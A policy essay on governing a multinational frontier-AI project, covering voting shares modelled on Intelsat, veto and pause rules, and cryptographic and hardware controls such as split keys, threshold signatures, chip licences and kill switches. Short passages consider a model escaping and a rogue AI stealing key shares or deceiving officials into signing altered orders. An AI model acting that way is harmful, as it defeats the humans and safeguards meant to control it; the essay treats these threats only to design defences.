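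Even under a well-enforced limit, continued algorithmic research would create a growing risk. Larsen and colleagues point out that developers would accumulate improvements they could not use, and a thief or a country that left the treaty could use them all at once. The project should therefore keep its efficiency gains secret, even if it publishes its safety research. A workable rule for the ban would use compute to decide whom to inspect and measured abilities to decide what to stop.

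### Whether middle powers can afford the frontier

The bridge powers' plan includes no ban, so they would not need anyone's approval, but they would have to pay for a frontier project without American money. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of the world's leading training run and computing cluster by extending past trends.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
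| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The €30–35 billion that European planners once proposed for a CERN for AI would roughly cover the 2028 cluster and one training run. The European Future AI Lab's initial funding would pay for less than half of a leading run in 2027. These comparisons use the cost of a single run or cluster, but a leading company may pay for several in a year, and the estimates for training runs leave out staff.

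Other forecasts are much higher. In January 2026, MacAskill expected the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the blueprint's trend continued to 2030, the cost would be about $38 billion. A group of rich countries could afford $38 billion, but almost no coalition without the United States could afford $1 trillion.

Anthropic's disclosure in December gives the bridge powers some hope. At the speed assumed earlier, JUPITER could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about four months, and a European gigafactory could do it in one. But the bridge powers don't have Anthropic's algorithms. If theirs were a year behind, they would need about six times the compute, and the gigafactory would take nearly six months. They would also need compute for the many experiments that come before a successful run.

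Researchers may be as hard to get as money. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. The count includes anyone born in such a country who now works in California, so it shows how many might have a reason to return but gives little evidence of how many would. The partnership would also depend on American chips, whose sale the US government could block.

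MacAskill suggests that the other democracies could spend the same money on as many chips as possible and pledge to use them only in an international project. This would give them bargaining power before talks with Washington began. It would not add a competitor to the race, because they would not need to train another frontier model to make their offer credible.

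## Dividing votes and vetoes

The other democracies will probably lose much of their bargaining power after they join, so they need to use it to secure votes beforehand. MacAskill takes his voting rules from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

Intelsat used weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others, usually because they pay more or use more of the service. A supermajority rule can stop the largest member from deciding everything. If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, any group with more than one third can block it. Political scientists call this group a blocking coalition, and a member that can block a decision alone has a veto.

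### Intelsat's rules

The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in August 1964. They based each member's votes on its expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), lists every member's share in an annex.

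| Members | Percentage of votes in 1964 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61 |
| United Kingdom, France and West Germany | 20.6 |
| Other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

Newcomers could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank proportionally to make room. The US share could therefore never fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives an original US share of 60.1 per cent and a floor of 50.5, but the shares in the annex add up to 100 per cent only if the US share is 61.

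Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, so the US could settle them alone. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and any contract over $500,000, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 points, which at first meant 73.5 per cent. The US had a veto on these matters because the other members held only 39 per cent between them. But the US also needed 12.5 points from other members, so the Europeans, who held 30.5, could block a proposal by voting together.

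If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the US could then overrule every European member on those decisions if the three voted with it. The US had insisted on including them in the talks as a counterweight to Europe.

The fixed margin also worked against the Europeans as Intelsat grew, because the US could use newcomers' votes towards the 12.5 points it needed. Once newcomers held about 4.5 per cent of the votes, the Europeans could no longer block a decision alone. A founding member of an AI project should check what happens to its veto when others join.

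In practice, most decisions were unanimous. But the US had power outside the voting rules, which gave the others a reason to agree. Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979, and a White House policy memorandum, *NSAM 338-R* (1965), restricted American help with foreign communications satellites, including launches, to protect the single global system. Officials could also refuse export licences for the technology, according to *National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs)*. COMSAT, the private company that cast the American votes, also managed the whole system. In an AI project, a government that supplies the chips and supervises the developer could have much more power than its votes give it.

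### Why the United States accepted limits

The United States could have built the satellites alone. COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the treaty existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology.

According to Forethought, the US shared control mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Imposing the system on other countries would have undermined that, especially in the developing world. The US also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory, and to agree on radio frequencies in an international body where each country had one vote. The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries.

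Congress committed the US to a global satellite system in August 1962 without deciding how to share control of it. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985), the former State Department official recalled that "there really was no plan at all". Some of his colleagues preferred a UN-style body with one vote per country, but Carter expected that to become a debating society. The allies took two years to agree on the weighted voting system.

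They could agree that quickly because the terms were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position in return for a promise to renegotiate when they would be stronger. The US got control while the most important technical choices were still open. The treaty required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of it. The members hoped to have new rules in force by January 1970.

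The talks took 27 months, according to the chief American negotiator in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). The old rules stayed in force until the new ones took effect in February 1973, which gave the US three more years of majority control.

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), capped any member's vote at 40 per cent and shared the excess equally among the other governors on the board. An important decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however few votes they had. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three allies to block such a decision.

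COMSAT also lost management of the system, after a transition that lasted until 1979. Washburn thought the company gave way because its managers saw that an organisation with 69 members, and soon 79, had to change. The US also gave up the prohibition it had wanted on regional satellite systems. Intelsat could find that a proposed system would harm it, but the finding was only a recommendation. By 1985 American regulators were themselves approving competitors to Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that they could go ahead even if the other members objected. Members of a merged AI project could ignore a ban on outside training runs just as easily if the project could only recommend that they obey it.

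### Where the comparison with AGI fails

The Intelsat bargain made sense because the American lead in satellites was likely to shrink. The leader in AI might instead pull further ahead, especially if its models do much of the research. It would then have little reason to give up votes in a later negotiation, and the others would have little leverage left. Forethought acknowledges this possibility but also notes that the US depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites.

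Losing a vote would also matter more in an AI project than it did in Intelsat. A country outvoted in Intelsat might get a satellite it didn't like, and armed forces could build separate systems for secret communications. Members of an AI project could be voting on a system that might escape their control, or that one member could use against the others.

MacAskill's draft treaty copies the temporary terms but sets a late deadline for replacing them. The members must agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years after AGI, the leading member may no longer need anyone else's chips, money or researchers, so the members should renegotiate before the first training run they expect to automate most AI research.

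The treaty should also state what happens if the talks fail. At Intelsat the old rules continued, which rewarded the strongest member for waiting. An AI treaty could apply a 40 per cent cap automatically at the deadline, which would give the US a reason to settle earlier.

### An audit of MacAskill's shares

In MacAskill's plan, the United States holds 52 per cent of the project's equity, and the eight other founding members share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, and the project sells the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

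The US can veto any major decision, because everyone else together has at most 48 per cent of the votes. The eight other founders can't block anything with their 15 per cent, but any four of them can block a decision under the founders' rule, which requires six of the nine founders to agree. The four chip suppliers (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could do this together. To overcome their opposition, the US would need to win over one of them and have the support of its four intelligence allies.

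The vote count is much weaker than it looks. Unsold shares and shares that companies buy carry no votes, so the American share of the votes depends on who buys the 23 per cent and whether the 10 per cent reserve carries votes.

| Who has bought the 23 points | US share if the reserve votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only companies | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | 52 of 67 (77.6%) |
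| Countries have bought half | 52 of 88.5 (58.8%) | 52 of 78.5 (66.2%) |
| Countries have bought everything | 52 of 100 (52%) | 52 of 90 (57.8%) |

Until countries start buying, the US passes the two-thirds test alone. Its 52 points are two thirds of 78, so it can no longer do so once the voting total exceeds 78. To bring that about, countries have to buy slightly more than one point if the reserve has votes, or more than eleven if it doesn't. The draft doesn't specify whether the reserve has votes, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so the reserve may well have none.

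During this period only the founders' rule would restrain the United States, and the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves that rule out. The draft requires only two thirds of the votes, even for amendments. If the members signed it as written, the US could immediately rewrite the treaty on its own. The omission is probably a mistake, because MacAskill clearly wants the allies to have a say in major decisions. But a government in a hurry might well start from the draft.

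The plan also gives board seats only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the eight founders divided their 15 points in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get well under 1 per cent. It would have a founder's right of consent but no seat at the meetings where the others discussed the decisions that needed its consent.

One repair would be to require 66.7 of the full 100 points, whoever owned them. But if companies bought all 23 points and the reserve didn't vote, the US and the other founders would have exactly 67 between them, and any founder with more than about a third of a point could block every major decision. Intelsat's 40 per cent cap would work better, because the US would always need allies, but Washington might refuse it at the outset. The simplest repair is to put the founders' rule into the treaty and require the same consent to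 change it. That rule counts countries, so share sales wouldn't affect it.

### Which decisions need broad consent

The draft treaty requires a supermajority for the project's policy on scaling up its models and for major decisions, which include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting what values the AI may have, deploying it and releasing its weights. A simple majority decides everything else, so the US can decide those matters alone as long as it has more than half the votes. The draft doesn't mention individual training runs, use of a model inside the project, or the appointment and dismissal of the director.

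Omitting internal use is a serious mistake, because a power grab may need only exclusive access to a model. The treaty should define deployment as any use beyond agreed safety tests. The AI's specified values need the same protection. A member that could change them alone could make the model favour its own government, and every other safeguard would then depend on a biased system.

| Decision | Draft treaty | Safer rule |
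|---|---|---|
| Change the AI's specified values | Two thirds of votes | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
| Start a large training run | Simple majority, within the agreed scaling policy | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
| Deploy a model, including inside the project | Two thirds of votes, but internal use may not count | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
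| Release weights | Two thirds of votes | Two thirds of votes and eight of nine founders, because nobody can recall them |
| Pause training or use | Simple majority | Any three founders, for 30 days |
| Resume after a pause | Simple majority | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders |

Enforcement is also a major decision in the draft, so the US could veto any action against itself. A member accused of breaking the rules should have no vote on its own case, and the two-thirds threshold should apply to the remaining votes.

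Somebody also has to decide which decisions are major. Under Intelsat's 1973 rules, the board's chair ruled on whether a question was substantive or procedural, and two thirds of the governors present could overrule the chair. In an AI project, a chair close to the largest member could classify a dangerous experiment as routine. It would be safer to treat a decision as major whenever any three founders ask.

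### Why stopping should be easier than starting

Suppose a model really is dangerous and each of the nine founders has a 50 per cent chance of recognising it. Suppose also that when a model is safe, each founder has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If the founders judge independently, the threshold for a pause has these effects:

| Founders needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe one |
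|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 37% |
| 2 | 98% | 7% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 25% | Almost none |

If a pause needed votes from six founders, as a launch does, the project would miss a real danger three times out of four. A threshold of two or three would catch most real dangers and cause few unnecessary pauses. These figures are invented, and real founders would read many of the same reports and make many of the same mistakes. But missing a danger is also worse than pausing unnecessarily, because the harm could be irreversible, while a pause wastes a few weeks.

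A vote would be too slow if a model were already escaping, so the staff on duty need the authority to shut it down at once and explain themselves afterwards. The founders could meet within three days to review the shutdown, and the model would stay off until they agreed to restart it. The model would also stay off if too few members came to the meeting, because otherwise a member that wanted it running could get it restarted by having its allies skip the meeting.

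Emergency powers should only allow people to stop things. A director who could also use them to start a training run or deploy a model would have a strong reason to declare an emergency. A foreign rival's breakthrough would be a tempting excuse, and that is when the other members would most want a vote.

### Deadlock and vetoes in bad faith

Brundage warns that a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint project while its own catches up. Three 60-day delays would be enough to close a six-month gap. The member would cite safety each time, and it might be right, since frontier models do have safety problems. In MacAskill's plan, the US could force these delays alone, while any other founder would need three partners.

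A founder might block a decision to gain time for a secret project. The members could deter this by requiring any founder that blocks a decision to open its data centres to inspectors during the delay. A founder with honest doubts would lose little, but one with a secret project would have to stop work on it, hide it better or withdraw its objection. Inspectors might still miss a hidden site, so the rule works best alongside a registry of advanced chips.

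A blocking founder should also have to say what evidence would persuade it to withdraw its veto. If independent testers later produced that evidence, the veto could lapse unless another founder supported it. This would stop a member from inventing a new objection every two months. It would also give the testers considerable influence, so no single member should appoint them.

Intelsat's solution to deadlock was to lower the voting threshold after 60 days. This would suit budgets and ordinary contracts, but it would be dangerous for training and deployment, because supporters of a risky launch could wait for the threshold to fall. If the members can't agree on whether a model is safe, it should stay off. Security spending, however, should go ahead unless a majority of the founders object, because delay would leave the project vulnerable to theft.

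A project might also become too deadlocked to do anything useful. Brundage worries that formal voting could leave only policies that nobody objects to, and he asks how the members could wind such a project down gracefully. They would need to agree in advance on who gets the chips and what happens to the weights. Otherwise, the member with physical control of both would gain the most from a breakdown and might try to cause one.

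Brundage also suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no stake in any member's secret project. A small panel could, by chance, have a majority that favours one government. If 30 per cent of the pool favours that government, the chance is about 10 per cent for a panel of nine and well below one in 10,000 for a panel of 101.

Such a panel could help decide what values the AI should have or how much risk the public will accept. It could also judge whether a founder's repeated vetoes are sincere. It would be much less useful in an emergency, when there is no time to brief a hundred people. The panel would also depend on experts to explain the evidence, so anyone who controlled the briefings could steer the result. Each founder should therefore be able to submit its own evidence. The project should draw the names only after all the briefings are complete, so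 that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe or threaten.

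## Technical controls that need several parties' consent

If the largest member's engineers hold all the passwords, they can start a model even after the members vote against it. The founders can make such votes binding by setting up the machines so that a model won't run until enough members have each supplied a credential that no other member holds.

MacAskill's plan for Forethought includes two controls of this kind. The project would, "if technically feasible", encrypt its weights and divide the means of decrypting them among the nine founding countries, so that six would have to agree before anyone could use a model. The leaders of all nine countries would also have access to kill switches that remotely disable chips or a data centre. Both controls are meant to guard against a US takeover of the data centres after AGI exists.

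Splitting an encryption key among several parties protects a model's weights well while they are stored on a disk or moving between sites. It does much less while the weights are in use in the memory of working chips, because the chips need the unencrypted numbers to compute with.

### Splitting a key

The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, so the project would encrypt them with a standard cipher and split only the 256-bit key. Cutting the key into nine pieces would work badly because each piece would reveal part of the key, and losing any piece would make the weights unreadable.

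Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a better method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, say 17, and draws the line *y* = 42 + 17*x*. The three holders get the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93 respectively. If the first and third holders meet, they can work out that the line rises 34 over two steps, or 17 per step. They then subtract 17 from 59 to get the height at *x* = 0, which is the secret, 42.

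The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 59, and every possible secret has a slope that fits. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number (101 would do here), which makes every secret equally likely to someone with one share.

A threshold rule, or *m*-of-*n* rule, requires the consent of at least *m* out of *n* key holders. For larger thresholds the dealer uses a curve:

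*f*(*x*) = *S* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₘ₋₁*x*ᵐ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

Here *S* is the secret, *p* is the prime and the other coefficients are random. Any *m* points determine the curve, while *m* − 1 points are consistent with every possible value of *S*. A 6-of-9 rule needs five random coefficients. Someone who stole five shares would learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they had.

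The holders can renew their shares without changing the key by adding to them the values of a new random curve that equals zero at *x* = 0. A thief who copied three shares last year then can't combine them with three from this year to get the key. The holders must destroy the old shares, because any six of those still give the key.

A key split among several holders is most vulnerable when the whole key exists in one place, because whoever creates or reassembles it could keep a copy. The holders can avoid the risk at creation by generating the key jointly. To avoid the risk at reassembly, they must never reassemble the key, or do so only inside a machine that nobody can look into.

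### Signing an order together

Some controls depend more on an authentic order, such as "run version 12 on these chips for 30 days", than on a secret. A digital signature can authenticate the order. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and a machine with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the order.

With a threshold signature, *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) explains, any *T* of *N* parties can sign, and a smaller group learns nothing about the private key. In a common type of signature, the signer computes

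*s* = *k* + *cx*

where *x* is the private key, *k* a fresh random number and *c* a number derived from the order. If each holder has Shamir shares of *x* and *k*, each can compute the same formula on those shares. The results are points on a new curve whose value at zero is *s*, so the group obtains a valid signature and nobody ever sees *x*.

Signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are harder for several parties to produce jointly. *TALUS* (2026) explains that ML-DSA, the main US standard for such signatures, includes a check that depends on secret values, and performing this check when those values are split among the parties takes extra rounds of messages. The quick threshold versions of ML-DSA work for only a handful of parties, and the versions for larger groups need many rounds. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) reports that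 most threshold signatures in use are still of the older kind, without this protection against quantum computers.

Standards are also some way off. The US standards agency, NIST, invited designs in January through *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). In September and October, it was still holding preview talks, 24 in all, which come before teams submit full packages.

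A nine-member project can manage without threshold signatures. Its machines could store nine public keys and accept an order only if it carries valid signatures from six members. This works with ordinary ML-DSA and records which members approved. Threshold signatures matter mainly for equipment that can check only one signature.

### A working precedent

The internet's address system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has used shared control of a key since 2010. Signatures let computers detect forged answers, and all these signatures depend on that key, the root zone's key signing key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out who may use it.

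The key sits in tamper-resistant devices in guarded facilities. To activate a device, three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their smartcards. None of the seven may belong to the organisations that run the root zone, and enough of them must stay in the room while the device is active. Recovering the key from backups requires five of seven shares, held by outsiders who must prove every year that they still have them. The higher threshold makes sense because someone who could rebuild the key elsewhere could use it without the officers.

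The officers' power depends partly on procedure. Every smartcard has the same published PIN, 11223344, and the cards stay inside the facility in safe deposit boxes. The officers hold the keys to those boxes. A dishonest operator could presumably drill open three of them, so the system relies on this being hard to do unnoticed.

According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the officers usually meet four times a year, and each ceremony approves the signatures for the next three months, so the approvals would run out if the meetings stopped. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, one ceremony approved nine months of signatures at once, and the next didn't take place until February 2021. An AI project with a similar emergency rule could run a model for nine months without a fresh vote, so its founders should set a short limit on such extensions.

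Replacing the root key is slow, even when planned. The operators generated the present one in April 2024 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026, about two and a half years later. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went to plan, though some systems may have had trouble. The operators could at least retire a stolen root key, whereas a stolen set of model weights keeps working.

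### Weights in use

The most practical protection for weights in use is confidential computing. The hardware keeps data encrypted in memory during processing and can prove which software is running, a proof that engineers call attestation. Combined with secret sharing, it would turn a vote into a running model like this:

1. The members agree on the software that will run the model, and each computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
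2. The key holders send the data centre a fresh random number.
3. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the random number, which shows that the statement is new.
4. Each holder checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and compares the fingerprints.
5. Six holders encrypt their shares so that only the protected area of that machine can read them.
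6. The software inside combines the shares, decrypts the weights and starts the model.
7. When the approval expires, the software erases the key and the weights.

No member ever holds the whole key, but the holders of its parts must trust the software and the chipmaker, which could certify a fake machine. Attestation proves only which program is running, so somebody has to inspect the program beforehand to check that it is safe.

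Brundage reported that the industry considered confidential computing impractical for frontier models, because a full-sized model didn't fit into the protected parts of a chip. It is becoming more practical. Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most language-model queries on one Nvidia H100 chip. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a system that extends the protection to a rack of 72 chips, though a training cluster of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 such racks.

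More seriously, research in 2025 showed that a person with physical access to the machines can defeat the secure hardware now in use. Confidential computing therefore protects well against remote hackers and most staff, but poorly against a host state that has seized the building.

### Computing on shares

Multi-party computation removes the need to trust one machine, because several computers calculate with shares of the weights and never put the weights together. Adding two secrets is easy because each holder only has to add its own shares. Suppose a second secret, 10, has shares of 15 and 20. The first two holders from the earlier example add these to the shares they already have and get 74 and 96. The line through those points starts at 52, which is 42 + 10. Multiplying two secrets takes extra messages between the computers, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each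 token.

This protection makes models run much more slowly. PUMA, a three-computer system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. SIGMA, a 2024 system that used graphics chips, needed 44 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A single chip does the same pass in a few hundredths of a second without the protection, so SIGMA was roughly a thousand times slower. At that rate, the JUPITER supercomputer's 24,000 chips would do the work of about 24 unprotected ones. Both systems also assume that every party follows the protocol and at most tries to see data it shouldn't, and guarding against parties that break the protocol adds further overhead.

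Researchers have kept improving these methods, but a frontier model has far more than 13 billion weights. For now, multi-party computation suits small jobs such as joint signing.

### A model in parts

The members could also keep different layers of the model in different countries. Each site would process its layers and pass the intermediate results on. Many existing methods for training across distant sites don't help here, because they give every site a full copy of the weights and merge the copies from time to time.

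The bandwidth needed between sites is manageable. Suppose training uses 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, as many tokens as Apertus was trained on, and each token requires sending 8,192 two-byte numbers to the next site. The link would have to carry about 1.7 million tokens, or 230 gigabits, a second in each direction, which a modern optical fibre can do. Pluralis, a company that works on decentralised training, reported in 2025 that it could compress this traffic by up to 99 per cent and train models with billions of weights over ordinary internet connections.

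Delay is a bigger problem when people use the model. If a token has to pass through nine sites and each hop takes 70 milliseconds, each conversation gets fewer than two tokens a second. The system can handle many conversations at once, but AI agents doing long tasks would be slow.

Dividing the layers among nine sites also gives each host a veto, since the model can't run without all nine. To get a 6-of-9 rule, the project could cut the model into 126 pieces and store each piece at a different set of four sites. Any six sites would then have every piece, and any five would lack exactly one.

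But this is far weaker than Shamir secret sharing, in which five shares would reveal nothing. Five of these sites would hold 125 of the 126 pieces. If they had enough compute, they could probably train a replacement for the missing piece, which would take much less compute than training a new model. Even the simple division into nine would leave eight conspirators with about 89 per cent of the weights. I would count on a split model only to slow down a seizure.

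### Chips that need permission

The controls so far protect a model that already exists. To control training, the members have to control the chips.

A chip licence is a signed message that allows a named chip to run for a certain number of hours or operations. The chip counts down, and when the licence runs out, it stops or runs very slowly until a new one arrives. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a digital licence, so the basic idea is familiar. A version that could resist a government's attempts to bypass it is much harder to build.

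Chips with an expiring licence stop when it runs out, even if no signal reaches them. A host that cut the data centre's outside connections would block a shutdown order, but it would also block the next licence. If the members stop renewing, chips with 30-day licences run for 15 more days on average, and chips with weekly licences run for three or four days.

Short licences cause more accidental stoppages, though. Suppose each approval needs six of nine holders and wrongly fails 8.6 per cent of the time, a figure explained below. With 30-day licences, a 100-day training run needs four approvals and has a 30 per cent chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Weekly licences raise that to 15 approvals and a 74 per cent chance. If only five holders had to approve, the chance with weekly licences would be 26 per cent. So it seems sensible to require six holders to start a run and five to continue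 it, while still letting any three founders order a pause.

Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, enforces the licence. Today a chip typically accepts any firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Someone with the manufacturer's signing key, or a government that can give the manufacturer orders, could install firmware that ignores licences. The project would need chips that accept a firmware update only if several members have signed it. Otherwise one party could switch off the 6-of-9 rule for licences.

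FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, combines these ideas. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out the proposal in 2025 reports. Each AI chip would get a second, smaller processor that monitors the chip's activity and can block it. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both and disable them if somebody broke in. Outsiders could examine the second processor's code, and the parties to an agreement could change its rules by signing an update together.

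A merged project could use FlexHEG to enforce a limit on outside training runs and lower the limit as algorithms improve, without replacing the chips. But a majority that controlled the updates could also use this flexibility to grab power, by writing a rule that turned off one member's chips. A rule change should therefore need at least as many signatures as a training run, and should take effect only after a delay in which members can object.

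| Control | What it protects | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Keys for stored and moving weights | In use for decades |
| Threshold signatures | Orders and updates | Older types in use; quantum-resistant types not yet standardised |
| Confidential computing | Weights in use | On sale, but weak against whoever has the machines |
| Multi-party computation | Weights in use | Works on small models, too slow for frontier ones |
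| Model divided among sites | Weights in use and in training | Experiments with billions of weights |
| Expiring chip licences | Training and use | Designs, and commercial systems with much weaker security |
| Firmware with several signatures | Every control built into the chips | Familiar technique, but chipmakers keep the keys |
| FlexHEG | Training and use | Proposal and early prototypes |

A project founded in 2027 could adopt secret sharing and multiple signatures immediately, but it would have to rely on guards and inspectors to oversee most of what happens inside the chips.

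### How many holders should have to agree

A high threshold makes it harder for a conspiracy to release the weights and easier for a few members to block a legitimate request. Take nine key holders. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being under someone else's control, through bribery, blackmail, hacking or a coup, and a 20 per cent chance of refusing a proper request. If the holders are independent, the binomial formula gives these results:

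| Holders who must agree | Wrongful release | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 8.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 26% |

The table's inputs are invented, but it shows what a designer has to believe to prefer one rule over another. Requiring six holders instead of five prevents about one wrongful release for every 80 extra wrongful blocks, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful release is more than 80 times as bad as a wrongful block. That is easy to believe for model weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. Requiring seven instead of six makes sense only if a wrongful release is at least about 2,900 times as bad. Six of nine therefore looks like a reasonable choice for decrypting a model.

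Holders can also lose their shares. Under a 6-of-9 rule, losing four shares would make the key unrecoverable. Annual checks like IANA's would catch most losses in time to issue new shares.

A rogue AI could attack the holders too. A model that is good at hacking might steal shares or show an official a harmless order while the official's computer signs a different one. The holders should keep their shares on devices with no network connection and read each order on the screen of the device that signs it.

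### Why allies are not independent

The very low figures in the table come from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if one key holder's capture doesn't make another's more likely. The founding countries in MacAskill's proposal don't meet this condition, because several of them depend on the United States. If the United States brought along Japan, South Korea and its four intelligence allies, it would have seven of the nine keys, and even the strictest rule in the table would fail.

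Even a small chance of a shared failure can account for most of the risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a single event compromises six holders at once, the risk of wrongful release under the 6-of-9 rule rises from 0.006 per cent to about 1 per cent, more than 150 times as high. Raising the threshold to seven would prevent that event from causing a release by itself, but would not protect against one that compromised all nine holders.

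If all nine governments bought the same model of key-storage device, one flaw could expose every share. Refusals are also correlated, since a trade dispute with Washington might lead several allies to withhold consent in the same week.

Giving some key shares to countries outside the American alliance system would help. A key holder doesn't need to be a founder, own equity or see any research. Switzerland, Brazil or India could hold a share and check only that an order had passed a proper vote. The rule could require six signatures, including at least two from outside holders. The US government might well reject the outside holders. Using devices and software from several suppliers would deal with much of the technical risk.

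### Kill switches

The plan gives the leaders of all nine founders access to the kill switches, but it is unclear whether one leader could use them alone. If so, any founder could stop a rogue model or resist an American takeover within minutes, but could also threaten to shut down hospitals and companies that had come to depend on the project's models.

If each of the nine holders has a 5 per cent chance a year of misusing the switch, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. Requiring two holders to act together cuts the chance of misuse to 7 per cent, and requiring three cuts it to 0.8 per cent. Requiring two or three is therefore better than requiring one, since either threshold still caught more than 90 per cent of real dangers in the earlier example of founders voting on a pause.

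The switch should stop the chips for a limited time and leave the encrypted weights in storage. The members would then lose only some days of work in a false alarm, and misuse would be less tempting. A switch that permanently destroyed the chips would better deter a host from seizing the building, but a forged order or a software error could ruin hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

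No kill switch can reach a stolen copy of the weights on someone else's chips.

### The weaknesses found in 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered that some of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than experts believed. The flaws are mathematical, so better programming won't remove them. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. They did not name the affected algorithms.

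Experts have tried to work out which cryptographic methods are affected from advice that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier. The most likely candidates are the older methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, which are based on elliptic curves or RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA may work as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency already preferred the same alternatives in its earlier guidance. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had a confidential briefing and advises people to assume that both families are affected.

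The guidance doesn't say that any algorithm is broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and about algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A designer should plan as if one is broken, since the remedy is the same either way.

| Part of the system | What its security rests on | Position in December 2026 |
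|---|---|---|
| Shamir's secret sharing | A proof that holds against any computer | No new algorithm can break it |
| Encryption of stored weights | A cipher such as AES, which nobody has proved secure | No known practical attack on the full cipher |
| Links that carry weights or shares | RSA or elliptic curves in older systems, ML-KEM in newer ones | Older methods in doubt, ML-KEM unaffected |
| Signed orders, firmware and attestation | RSA or elliptic curves in most systems, ML-DSA in a few | Older methods in doubt, ML-DSA unaffected |
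| Multi-party computation | In some versions only an honest majority, in others breakable mathematics as well | Depends on the version |
| Guards, power switches and a model divided among sites | No mathematics | Unaffected |

AI has also been searching for weaknesses in the parts that still look safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, which doesn't threaten the full cipher, and a serious attack on HAWK, a newer signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. In late November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks that are already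 impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack doesn't break the standards.

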